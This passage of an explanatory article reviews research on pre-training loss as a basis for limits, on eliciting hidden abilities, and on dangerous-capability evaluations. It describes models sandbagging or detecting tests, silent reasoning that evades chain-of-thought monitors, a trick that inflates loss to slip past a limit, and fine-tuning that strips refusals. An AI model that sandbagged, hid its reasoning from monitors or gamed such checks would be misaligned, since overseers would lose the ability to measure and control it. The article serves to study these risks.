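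gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an unexciting explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then scaled up in quick succession with computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks METR should have discussed it as the explanation to beat.

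If gw is right, the steep line partly reflects OpenAI catching up, and extending it far into the future would be a mistake. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in a little under four years, or about 0.06 a year. That rate is well above the first of METR's slopes and well below the second.

Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published on 4 December in reply to Pachocki, fit this explanation fairly well. METR's researchers think that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear. According to Techkoll, they attribute part of the difference to the years before, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so these curves don't show which company's models predict better.

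The measurements themselves are also in doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could produce such an artefact. Suppose a piece of code has 100 tokens and a model's total loss on it is 91, or 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 90 longer tokens and the total loss is still 91, the loss per token rises to 1.01. That increase is larger than the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though the model predicts the code just as well as before. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the published figures correct for this. If they don't, the flat stretch of the curve may hide some progress.

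### Models with the same loss and different abilities

GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best models take more than a year to improve by 22 points. OpenAI had trained o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Pre-training loss doesn't reflect this training because it is measured on the base model.

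Kaplan makes this point about Anthropic's models too. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he thinks it misses too much to be the basis for a limit. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models on the Epoch index and other measures, with almost no change in loss. Pachocki doesn't dispute this, and he acknowledges in his own post that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

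Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and companies turned to reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and finds that OpenAI's models account for the acceleration. OpenAI's models therefore improved faster during a period when their loss was almost flat.

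Anthropic's scores also began improving about twice as fast as before, but only in late 2025. Many people attribute this to AI agents helping with research. nostalgebraist asks whether the cause might instead be large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic benefited from later than OpenAI did. That would also explain why each company sped up once, and why the industry isn't moving at four times its original pace.

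In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss suddenly fell much faster, but neither the Epoch index nor a similar METR index shows a break at that time. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of reasoning. Both indices let models write as much as they need. A model that uses the extra output better can therefore score higher with hardly any change in its base model's loss, and a model with a much better base may gain less than expected if it uses the extra output no better than before. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its research notes get less review than its reports.

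### How much progress a limit on loss would leave

If developers kept loss fixed, their models would still improve. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much, using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This allowed him to measure the loss of every base model on the same texts, all written after the models' training data ended, and to correct for their different tokenizers. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted a formula of this form:

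index score = *a* − *b* × (log loss of the base model) + *c* × (release date in years)

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The number *c* is the yearly gain among models whose base models predict equally well. Ivanov estimates *c* at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace would remain if loss were held fixed.

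Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, or, allowing for uncertainty, cut it to between 35% and 75% of what it would have been. He doesn't consider this a decisive objection, because half speed may be as much of a slowdown as anyone wants.

The estimate may not hold if developers face limits on lowering the loss, because it comes from a period when they could improve their base models and their post-training at the same time. If they could no longer lower the loss, they would presumably move people and chips to post-training, which could raise the 6.9 figure. But without better base models, post-training might also run out of things to improve, and then the figure would fall. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies even to today's leading closed models.

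Ivanov's data help address one criticism of OpenAI's figures, that a test set of code makes recent models look better than they are because developers now train them more heavily on code. He measured loss separately on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material. The three losses rose and fell together, and the main result was nearly the same whichever he used. Losses on individual datasets agreed less well, which is a reason not to rely on a single small one.

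### Why equal drops in loss can bring unequal gains

A model's average loss doesn't show which tokens it has learned to predict. Suppose one token in ten in OpenAI's code is the name of an in-house function, and a new model raises its probability for these names from 50% to 61%. The loss on each name falls by 0.2, so the average falls by 0.02. Another model improves only on the one token in a hundred that requires working out what an algorithm will return, and raises its probability for these tokens from 12% to 89%. Its average loss also falls by 0.02. The first model has become more familiar with OpenAI's naming habits, while the second has probably gained a new ability to work out what algorithms return.

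The relationship is even more uneven for long tasks, because one mistake can spoil the whole result. For example, a proof with 100 steps, assumed to be independent, fails if any step is wrong.

| Chance of getting each step right | Log loss per step | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | practically zero |
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 90% |

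Raising a model's accuracy per step from 80% to 90% lowers the loss per step by 0.118, but the model still almost never finishes a proof. Going from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss by 0.009, a thirteenth as much, and turns an unreliable prover into a good one. Errors matter less in real proofs, because a model can notice a mistake and go back. Still, a similar effect may explain why OpenAI's models made little progress on open problems for a year and then solved several in quick succession. Cornelißen mentions a similar pattern in SWE-CoWork, a benchmark of office programming tasks, where the best agents pass nearly two thirds of the individual tests but fully complete only 8 of 101 tasks.

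The meaning of a drop in loss also depends on how much avoidable loss remains. Some of the loss on any text is unavoidable, and nobody knows how high this floor is for OpenAI's code. If the floor is 0.65, a model at 0.76 has only 0.11 of avoidable loss left, and a further drop of 0.05 would remove nearly half of it. If the floor is 0.30, the same drop would remove about a ninth. Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of his measure, since small improvements near the floor could correspond to large jumps in ability.

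Ability has no natural unit. On an index like Epoch's, the distance between two scores depends on the statistical model its makers chose, so nobody can say whether ten points at the top of the scale represent as much additional ability as ten points at the bottom.

### How a capable model can have a high loss

Ivanov gives the absurd but valid example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The test text will eventually contain a Z, and the model's loss will then be infinite because it gave that letter a probability of zero. The model can still be arbitrarily capable at everything that doesn't require a Z.

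A less extreme version would still defeat a limit on loss. Suppose a developer makes a model with a loss of 0.76 assign a probability of one in a billion to some common token, such as one kind of bracket. The loss is then 20.7 each time that token appears. If the token makes up one in 140 of all tokens, the average loss rises by about 0.15, and the model appears to predict no better than GPT-4. The developer could undo the change before deploying the model. An inspector who looked at the loss on each token would catch this trick at once, but Ivanov suspects that there are cleverer ones.

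A capable model can also have a high loss without any deception. A model trained on very little code will predict OpenAI's code badly, however capable it is in chemistry or law. A model that always predicts the correct line will have a high loss on code full of bugs, just as a careful speller does badly at predicting an author who often misspells "necessary". Cornelißen also cites January 2026 work by Google DeepMind researchers showing that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the better one.

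Prediction and ability diverge in these examples by design or because of an odd choice of test. They are much more closely connected among models that developers have built in similar ways and tested on varied text. Ivanov finds this in his own regression, where loss helps to predict scores quite well once he accounts for release date.

### Loss and reasoning that nobody can read

Loss seems to be an especially good indicator of how much a model can work out without writing anything down. This matters for safety because developers now watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. They have less to read if the model can do the same work without writing it down.

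虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI, in research published on 10 November, found that its models got better at complex reasoning without a written chain of thought as their pre-training loss fell. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence and found a strong correlation between the loss of base models and what the finished models can do without written reasoning.

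When a web page states a problem and then immediately gives the answer, a model training on that page has to predict the answer in one pass through its network, without writing out intermediate steps. Every improvement in this silent calculation lowers its loss on such pages. Reinforcement learning on long written solutions instead rewards making good use of written steps. The two kinds of training may therefore build different abilities, and prediction loss would track the ones built by prediction training.

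Some of the detailed results are available only through Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a satirical summary written by an AI model, so they need extra caution. According to Barlark, draganover estimates that OpenAI's best internal model can, without visible reasoning, do tasks that take a person 25 minutes (range 15 to 50), and that this could reach an hour in 2027. Such abilities are hard for outsiders to study because they can't always switch a model's reasoning off. The analysis excluded any Claude model that reasoned anyway on more than 10% of samples and counted the remaining samples with reasoning as wrong, which would make those models look weaker than they are. A check on 25 open-weight models measured loss on code, documents and chat messages from a single research team.

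Loss alone doesn't determine how much silent reasoning a model can do. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs its computation through the same layers several times before producing each token and so can do more silent work per token. Barlark reports that it scored 6.6 standard deviations higher on one test than the trend among earlier models would predict from its loss. OpenAI's own trend line includes Astra, which makes the model look less unusual than it is. According to Barlark, draganover concludes that stopping the growth of silent reasoning would probably require developers to stop lowering the loss, but that limiting loss alone wouldn't be enough, since a change of architecture can increase silent reasoning by itself. Pachocki's proposal partly anticipates this problem. He gives a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning as an example of a milestone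 that developers should reach before going past a limit.

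## Drawing out abilities that prediction training has built

OpenAI's o3 scored far above GPT-4o, although their base models predicted text about equally well. Reinforcement learning may have given o3 new abilities or made better use of abilities that prediction had already built. To find out which, researchers need to know what a base model can do before further training, and asking the model is a poor way to learn that.

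Given "What is the capital of Mongolia?", a base model may well write another quiz question, because web pages often list such questions one after another. If it answers, it may make the kind of mistake people post online, because pre-training never rewarded correctness itself. The model also picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so one attempt can miss a solution that a hundred attempts would find.

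### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap, the difference between a model's default score on a task and the best score anyone can get from it, is hard to measure. Nobody can be sure of having found the best score, so any measured gap is a minimum. The gap also depends on which methods count, from rewording a prompt to thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. Stronger methods tend to bring in more information from outside the model. If rewording the prompt is enough, the model must already have had nearly everything it needed, but this is much less certain after a long training run.

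Prompts and examples are the mildest method. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and tested it at many points during training. The model couldn't reliably follow an instruction to answer a question, so the researchers put eight solved problems before each new one to give it a pattern to continue. "TL;DR:" similarly prompted GPT-2 to write summaries.

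Room to write out reasoning can matter even more. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) selected problems on which models did better after reinforcement learning than before it when limited to about 4,000 tokens. Under that limit, the earlier versions scored 44% and the later ones 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the earlier versions scored 80% without any extra training, so much of their apparent weakness was due to a lack of space. However, these versions had already learned to reason at length, so they weren't base models.

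### What repeated attempts reveal

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. All *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@*k*, is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each try succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success in 256 tries is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. With *p* = 0.1%, the chance is about 23%. In practice, researchers draw *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones, and estimate pass@*k* as 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

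The formula applies to one problem at a time. If a model solves half the problems in a test 2% of the time and never solves the other half, its average success rate is also 1%, but with 256 tries per problem it solves only about 50% of them.

A success in 256 tries shows that the model can produce a solution, but someone still has to recognise it. Picking the one right answer out of 256 supplies up to log₂ 256 = 8 bits of information that the model didn't have. A computer can do this for a program with a good set of tests, so repeated sampling is a practical way to use the ability in programming, but it usually isn't practical for legal advice. Failing all 256 tries doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, since a model that succeeds 1.2% of the time will still fail 256 times in a row about once in 20.

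Some successes are lucky guesses. Every answer in the American mathematics competition AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 256 tries and a 64% chance in 1,024. Anyone who uses many tries to measure ability on such problems therefore has to read the working as well as the answer.

### Tools and further training

Tools can help a model with tasks that repeated attempts alone won't solve. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking for the nationality of a film's director. A model with a search tool first has to look up the director, then search for that person. If each attempt allows only one search, repeating the attempt doesn't help unless the model happens to know or guess part of the answer. The tool also supplies facts, so success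 depends on both the model and the tool.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations is even stronger, because it changes the model's parameters. The model may learn only what kind of answer people want from a few examples, but it may learn the skill itself from thousands.

Reinforcement learning needs only a program that marks each answer right or wrong, not demonstrations. If all the model's answers to a problem are wrong, they get the same mark, and the model learns nothing from that problem under the common methods. The formula for repeated attempts therefore also applies to training. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in a group of 16 answers, and a 40% chance in a group of 512. In a small training run on physics problems, Yang found that the rewards improved the model's success rate on a problem only after the model had produced a correct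 answer to it.

### Whether reinforcement learning reveals or creates ability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They gave both versions many tries at mathematics, programming and questions about images. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on competition mathematics.

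| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training quadrupled the model's first-try success rate on the training problems but slightly reduced the number it could solve in 256 tries. This is possible because the two columns depend on different problems. Raising the success rate on a problem from 10% to 50% greatly improves the first-try result but makes no visible difference over 256 tries. Lowering the rate on another problem from 1% to 0.1% hardly affects the first-try result, but it cuts the chance of solving that problem in 256 tries from 92% to 23%.

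On the 2024 AIME, a trained version of the same model solved 19 of the 30 problems over many tries, all of them among the 23 the base model solved. To rule out guessing, the researchers removed the problems the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, then read its working on the hardest ones it still got right. Five of the six clear cases had at least one sound solution. The programming results followed the same pattern, and programs that pass a set of tests are hardly ever lucky guesses.

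Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and don't go beyond it. By contrast, training a model on long solutions written by a stronger one raised its success rate however many tries it was given.

Many researchers replied that the training had been too short. ProRL (2025) trained a small model for thousands of steps on varied tasks and reported progress on problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling, including puzzles about shapes made of letters. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that ProRL's gains level off after about 3,000 steps with 16 answers per problem, and that scores start rising again with 512. The formula would predict this, since larger groups catch rarer successes. But better scores alone don't show that a model is solving new kinds of problem. Yang tested a later version of ProRL on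 physics problems and found that, by the main measure, its whole gain came from finishing within the limit of about 8,000 tokens.

Reinforcement learning seems to add more when the task is unfamiliar. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for a 2010 game about sorting robots, so a model can't have seen solutions written in it. A model with 4 billion parameters failed all 100 test problems in 128 tries each. At a success rate of one in a thousand, it should have succeeded about 13 times in those 12,800 attempts.

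Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because no answer earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and after this warm-up they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved less than 1% of problems, then it suddenly improved and eventually solved the whole test set. It's hard to describe this as merely revealing an ability. However, the partial credit supplied information that a pass-or-fail mark doesn't, and the trained models in the wider study still struggled with problems that needed an unconventional approach.

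Evidence from tool-using models is weaker than it first appears. Zhai and colleagues tested 100 questions that need two linked searches, allowing 64 tries at each. Reinforcement learning raised the number solved from 77 to 81, with five gained and one lost. On mathematics, which the training didn't cover, the model gained three problems and lost three, so differences of this size can easily be noise. The contrast with fine-tuning is more convincing. Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations for the same 200 training problems lowered the number solved to 73, and nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning, against one only after fine-tuning. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent does better with two tries than its base model with 16. However, Yue's base models often needed tens or hundreds of tries to catch up.

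Bansal and colleagues attribute the narrowing to fine-tuning the model on solutions before reinforcement learning. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to their base model, after only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, its success on grade-school mathematics rose from about 2% to 18% on one try, and its success in 32 tries also rose. When they fine-tuned the model first, reinforcement learning improved its success on one try but lowered its success in 32. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found the narrowing in their mathematics experiments, which also started directly from base models.

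*Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes training a trillion-parameter model, suggests that both sides may be right about different stages. The share of problems the model could solve at least once in 1,024 tries rose early in training, then levelled off, while its success on the first try kept improving. The developers think the early stage unlocked patterns dormant since pre-training. That is possible, but newly learned patterns could have produced the same early rise.

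The broadest recent check is Yang's, published in October 2026. It compares 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the reasoning models they started from. Each model got eight tries at every problem. Yang divided each change in score into three parts. The first two are finishing before the token limit and being right more often once finished. The third is the gain from problems that the earlier model finished but got wrong all eight times and the later model solved, minus the loss from problems where the reverse happened. This third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

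Yang examined 144 of these apparent discoveries, physics problems that only the trained version had solved, and only five still looked like discoveries afterward. The earlier version solved many of the others when given more tries, and some differed only in how the model wrote the answer. But all 20 models started from versions that had already learned long reasoning from stronger models, so they had less left to discover than a base model would. The results are also weak evidence about much larger training runs at leading companies.

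Yue concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, and this has held up well for standard training on familiar mathematics. The robot-sorting puzzles show that this isn't a general limit on reinforcement learning.

### Recovering a skill that researchers have hidden

In all these studies, researchers had to infer what the earlier model could do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training models to use certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Because they knew what each model could do with the password, they could check how much of that ability fine-tuning recovered without it.

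A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover the whole skill. Fine-tuning on one hidden skill could also recover others, including some locked behind different passwords. The second result is better evidence that the training uncovered existing abilities rather than teaching new ones, because demonstrations of one skill contain little information about another.

The researchers warned that the method may fail when nobody can supply good demonstrations, which could happen when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of any human demonstrator. Their models had also learned to underperform through brief extra training, whereas a base model that imitates weak writers learned to do so from all of its training text. The password experiments don't show whether that habit would be harder or easier to undo.

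### Weak supervisors and stronger models

Where good demonstrations don't exist, developers may have to train a model on answers worse than its own. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by training a larger model on labels from a small one, which stood in for the human supervisor and made many mistakes. If the larger model had copied its supervisor perfectly, it would have done no better. Yet GPT-4, trained by a supervisor at about GPT-2's level, came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

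The researchers' intuition was that the strong model already has the abilities the task requires, so the labels only have to indicate which ones to use. If so, a successful student should disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, give consistent answers, and need little change to get there. Some of the improvement may instead come from the student averaging out its supervisor's scattered mistakes, as the chess models did with weak players' blunders.

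Later theory describes some of the limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and their disagreement is 0.10 on the same scale, the student's error is at most 0.20. The paper also finds that the teacher's quality limits the student, and that training for too long makes the student fit the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor mislabels every question that contains a double negative. If training stops early, the student may learn only the general task, but if it continues too long, the student will also learn to mislabel those questions.

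### When a little training is enough

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, controlled which parts of a skill a model had before reinforcement learning. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, turning 12345 into 23451. The other adds three to the first digit, turning 23451 into 53451. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each. Three small models learned one operation or both, and some then saw 100 or 300 examples of the two combined. All went through the same reinforcement learning. The table gives their first-try success before and after that training.

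| What the model had learned | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| One operation, 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| One operation, 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| Both operations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
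| Both operations, 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

With 100 combined examples, every model that could already do both operations improved greatly, while every model that lacked one still failed completely. The examples were the same, so the difference came from the models' existing abilities. This supports the common inference that when a small amount of training produces a large improvement, most of the ability was probably there before.

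The inference is strongest when the improvement extends to things the training examples didn't cover, as it did for the password-locked models. It is weaker for simple skills, which a model can learn from scratch in a few hundred examples. The models in the third row of the table partly learned to use the missing operation this way.

A model can learn each part of a skill and still be unable to combine them, even after reinforcement learning. The models that knew both operations performed each one almost perfectly on its own, but none solved any test problems in 64 tries. Reinforcement learning then failed to improve two of them. Gemma improved because it had occasionally succeeded on the training problems, solving 6 out of 2,000 at least once in 64 tries. *OMEGA* (2025) found something similar in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed on problems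 that needed both. Their training never included such problems, so it never rewarded combining the skills.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, got better results by teaching models two skills separately before rewarding them for combining the two. Their questions about invented people required a model to join facts it had memorised with facts in the prompt. A model fine-tuned directly on such questions got 90% right when they followed familiar patterns, but only 18% when they involved a type of relationship absent from the training questions. Models that first learned to use each source separately, and then had reinforcement learning on the combined task, did consistently better on those unfamiliar questions.

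If a model needs heavy training, partial credit or a stronger model's solutions to succeed, that suggests the training supplied part of the ability. But many earlier failures don't prove that the ability was missing. The models in Qu's third group still scored almost zero when asked only to add three to the first digit, although they did this correctly within some complete solutions.

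## What this means for dangerous-capability evaluations

People often infer what a model can't do from what its developers built it to do. For example, they might reason that a model sold as a programming assistant doesn't need the skill of breaking into computers, so it won't have that skill and nobody needs to check.

A model's stated purpose doesn't put an upper limit on what it can do, because training optimises a proxy, which can reward abilities that the intended task never uses. For example, writing a peer review doesn't require recognising other people's prose, yet Claude Fable 5.2 can often name who wrote a review.

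Evaluators also can't assume that a model has every ability its training objective demands. Perfectly predicting a list of a number's prime factors requires factoring the number, but a model may never learn to do this. The Manhattan models gave nearly perfect directions without a coherent map. The objective can help evaluators guess which abilities to look for, but they can only find out whether a given model has them by measuring.

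A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something that would cause serious harm. Showing that a model can't do something is much harder than showing that it can. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, it has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or it may have refused, had poor tools or given up early.

### Whether Claude Mythos learned hacking as a by-product

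In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it gave only to selected partners because of its skill at attacking software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way into a program and have a complete attack by morning.

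According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic didn't explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, the argument from purpose failed here as one would expect. But a model can have one skill without the other, since Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws and almost never managed to exploit them.

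In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge suspects that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks using reinforcement learning. Millidge has no inside information and calls the idea highly speculative, but argues that cyberattacks suit this kind of training because there is a huge amount of free software to practise on and checking that an attack worked is much easier than devising one. The model also improved enormously in cybersecurity, considerably in programming and less in most other areas, and Millidge thinks that such uneven gains usually come from targeted training.

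The lopsided gains are weaker evidence than they look, because an attack often needs many steps and one mistake can ruin it. As with long proofs, a broad improvement in reliability can look like a sudden new ability. Anthropic also knows what it trained the model on and Millidge doesn't, so its statement deserves more weight. But the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out incidental training on security, since ordinary programming exercises may well include security flaws.

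The two explanations have different consequences for evaluators. If Anthropic is right, any developer that makes a model much better at programming will also make it better at attacking software, and should test for that even if the developer didn't want the skill. If Millidge is right, good practice environments are the scarce ingredient, and other groups that had them could train existing open models to the same level. Millidge expected this to happen within about a year. Evaluators who tested those open models only as released would then badly underestimate the danger.

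General programming ability also matters in Millidge's account, because reinforcement learning needs some early successes to reward. Two in several hundred attempts would be enough to begin. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions that sceptics have pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The cause of the skill therefore probably wasn't unique to Anthropic.

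### What it takes to show that a model can't do something

An evaluator who wants to show that a model lacks an ability has to make a serious attempt to bring it out. For AI agents, METR's guidelines (2024) call for evaluators to at least fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, let it reason in writing, and give it a command line and a way to keep track of long tasks. Evaluators make these improvements using practice tasks, then run the model on separate test tasks.

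How evaluators treat the remaining failures matters as much as the score. If the model refused, misread the format or stopped with most of its budget unused, a little more work would probably have fixed the problem. METR therefore recommends fixing it and running the task again, or counting the attempt as a success. If the model reasoned wrongly about a difficult technical point, and the evaluators had already tried to fix such errors on the practice tasks, the attempt counts as a failure. Finally, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one.

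METR described these recommendations as informed guesses and hadn't yet carried out a full evaluation that followed them. It suggested that evaluators test their methods on a password-locked model, though success there wouldn't guarantee that the methods could recover skills hidden in other ways.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor reported in METR's *Notes* that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because something in the environment looks fake. A model that recognises a capability test can sandbag more easily, though this finding doesn't show that models do. Fine-tuning is some protection, since it recovered most of the hidden skills in the password experiments.

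Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR found in another note that software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that pass a standard benchmark's tests. An evaluation that relies on automatic scoring may therefore raise a false alarm. This is usually less harmful than missing a real danger, but it still does harm if it delays a useful model.

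Even a good evaluation measures only what a model can do on the day of the test. METR (2024) recommends adding a safety margin, because the developer may improve the model before the next tests, or someone may steal it and improve it. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it can complete 50% of a set of attack tasks, and the best version so far completes 35%. If better tools and training keep adding two percentage points a month, the model will reach 47% in six months and 50% in seven and a half. The company could rely on the result for about six months, or for less time if it doesn't trust the trend.

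New versions of a model also need new tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023 and has had to keep making its tests harder. In April, it found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. That result was out of date by mid-May, after AISI had tested a newer version of the same model. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

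### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them, and anyone can retrain the model. Evaluators therefore have to consider what the model could do after retraining as well as what it can do at release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity before its release in August 2025. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

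Researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model could keep its general abilities. The released version had scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. During the retraining, the model's score rose above the experts' score of about 20%. Testing only the released version would have shown that it was unwilling to answer, but not how much it knew.

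For biology, the researchers also trained the model on specialist data and taught it to use a web browser better. They compared the retrained model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed this work and concluded that the model didn't reach High in either field.

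The training hardly helped in cybersecurity. After practice on 264 hacking puzzles, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the improvement could be due to chance. It completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. The released version had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, used its tools clumsily and abandoned promising approaches too soon.

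These are weaknesses in general competence, and Carlini and colleagues credit improvements in general competence for Mythos Preview's success eight months later. A model that fails at cyberattacks because it manages its time badly is safe only until somebody fixes that problem. If the model is open, somebody could fix it with a better training method or better software around the model, without using any security data.

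Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated what the model could do because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. Needing that many attempts would deter someone attacking a live system, where every attempt risks discovery, but not someone searching published code in private. The study is good evidence of what a well-funded attacker could have done in 2025, but weaker evidence of what one could do with the same weights several years later.

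### What developers' policies and the law require

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe AI risks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), seven of them covered elicitation. The table gives three examples. "Scaffolding" is software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task.

| Company | Strength of elicitation | When to test again |
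|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The best available scaffolding, the highest settings and a version that hardly ever refuses, with fine-tuning if the company will release the weights | For new frontier models, and when conditions change significantly, for example if users gain the ability to fine-tune |
| Google DeepMind | Scaffolding and other aids like those that people will probably use with the model | When a version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better |
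| Amazon | "Maximal capability evaluations" to find the limits of what the model can do | Before any major update that could meaningfully improve its abilities |

Microsoft's policy also includes fine-tuning a model to improve the ability being tested, with effort scaled to the resources attackers could have. OpenAI's policy treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". That is the right way to read it, but it means a low score alone can't justify a release.

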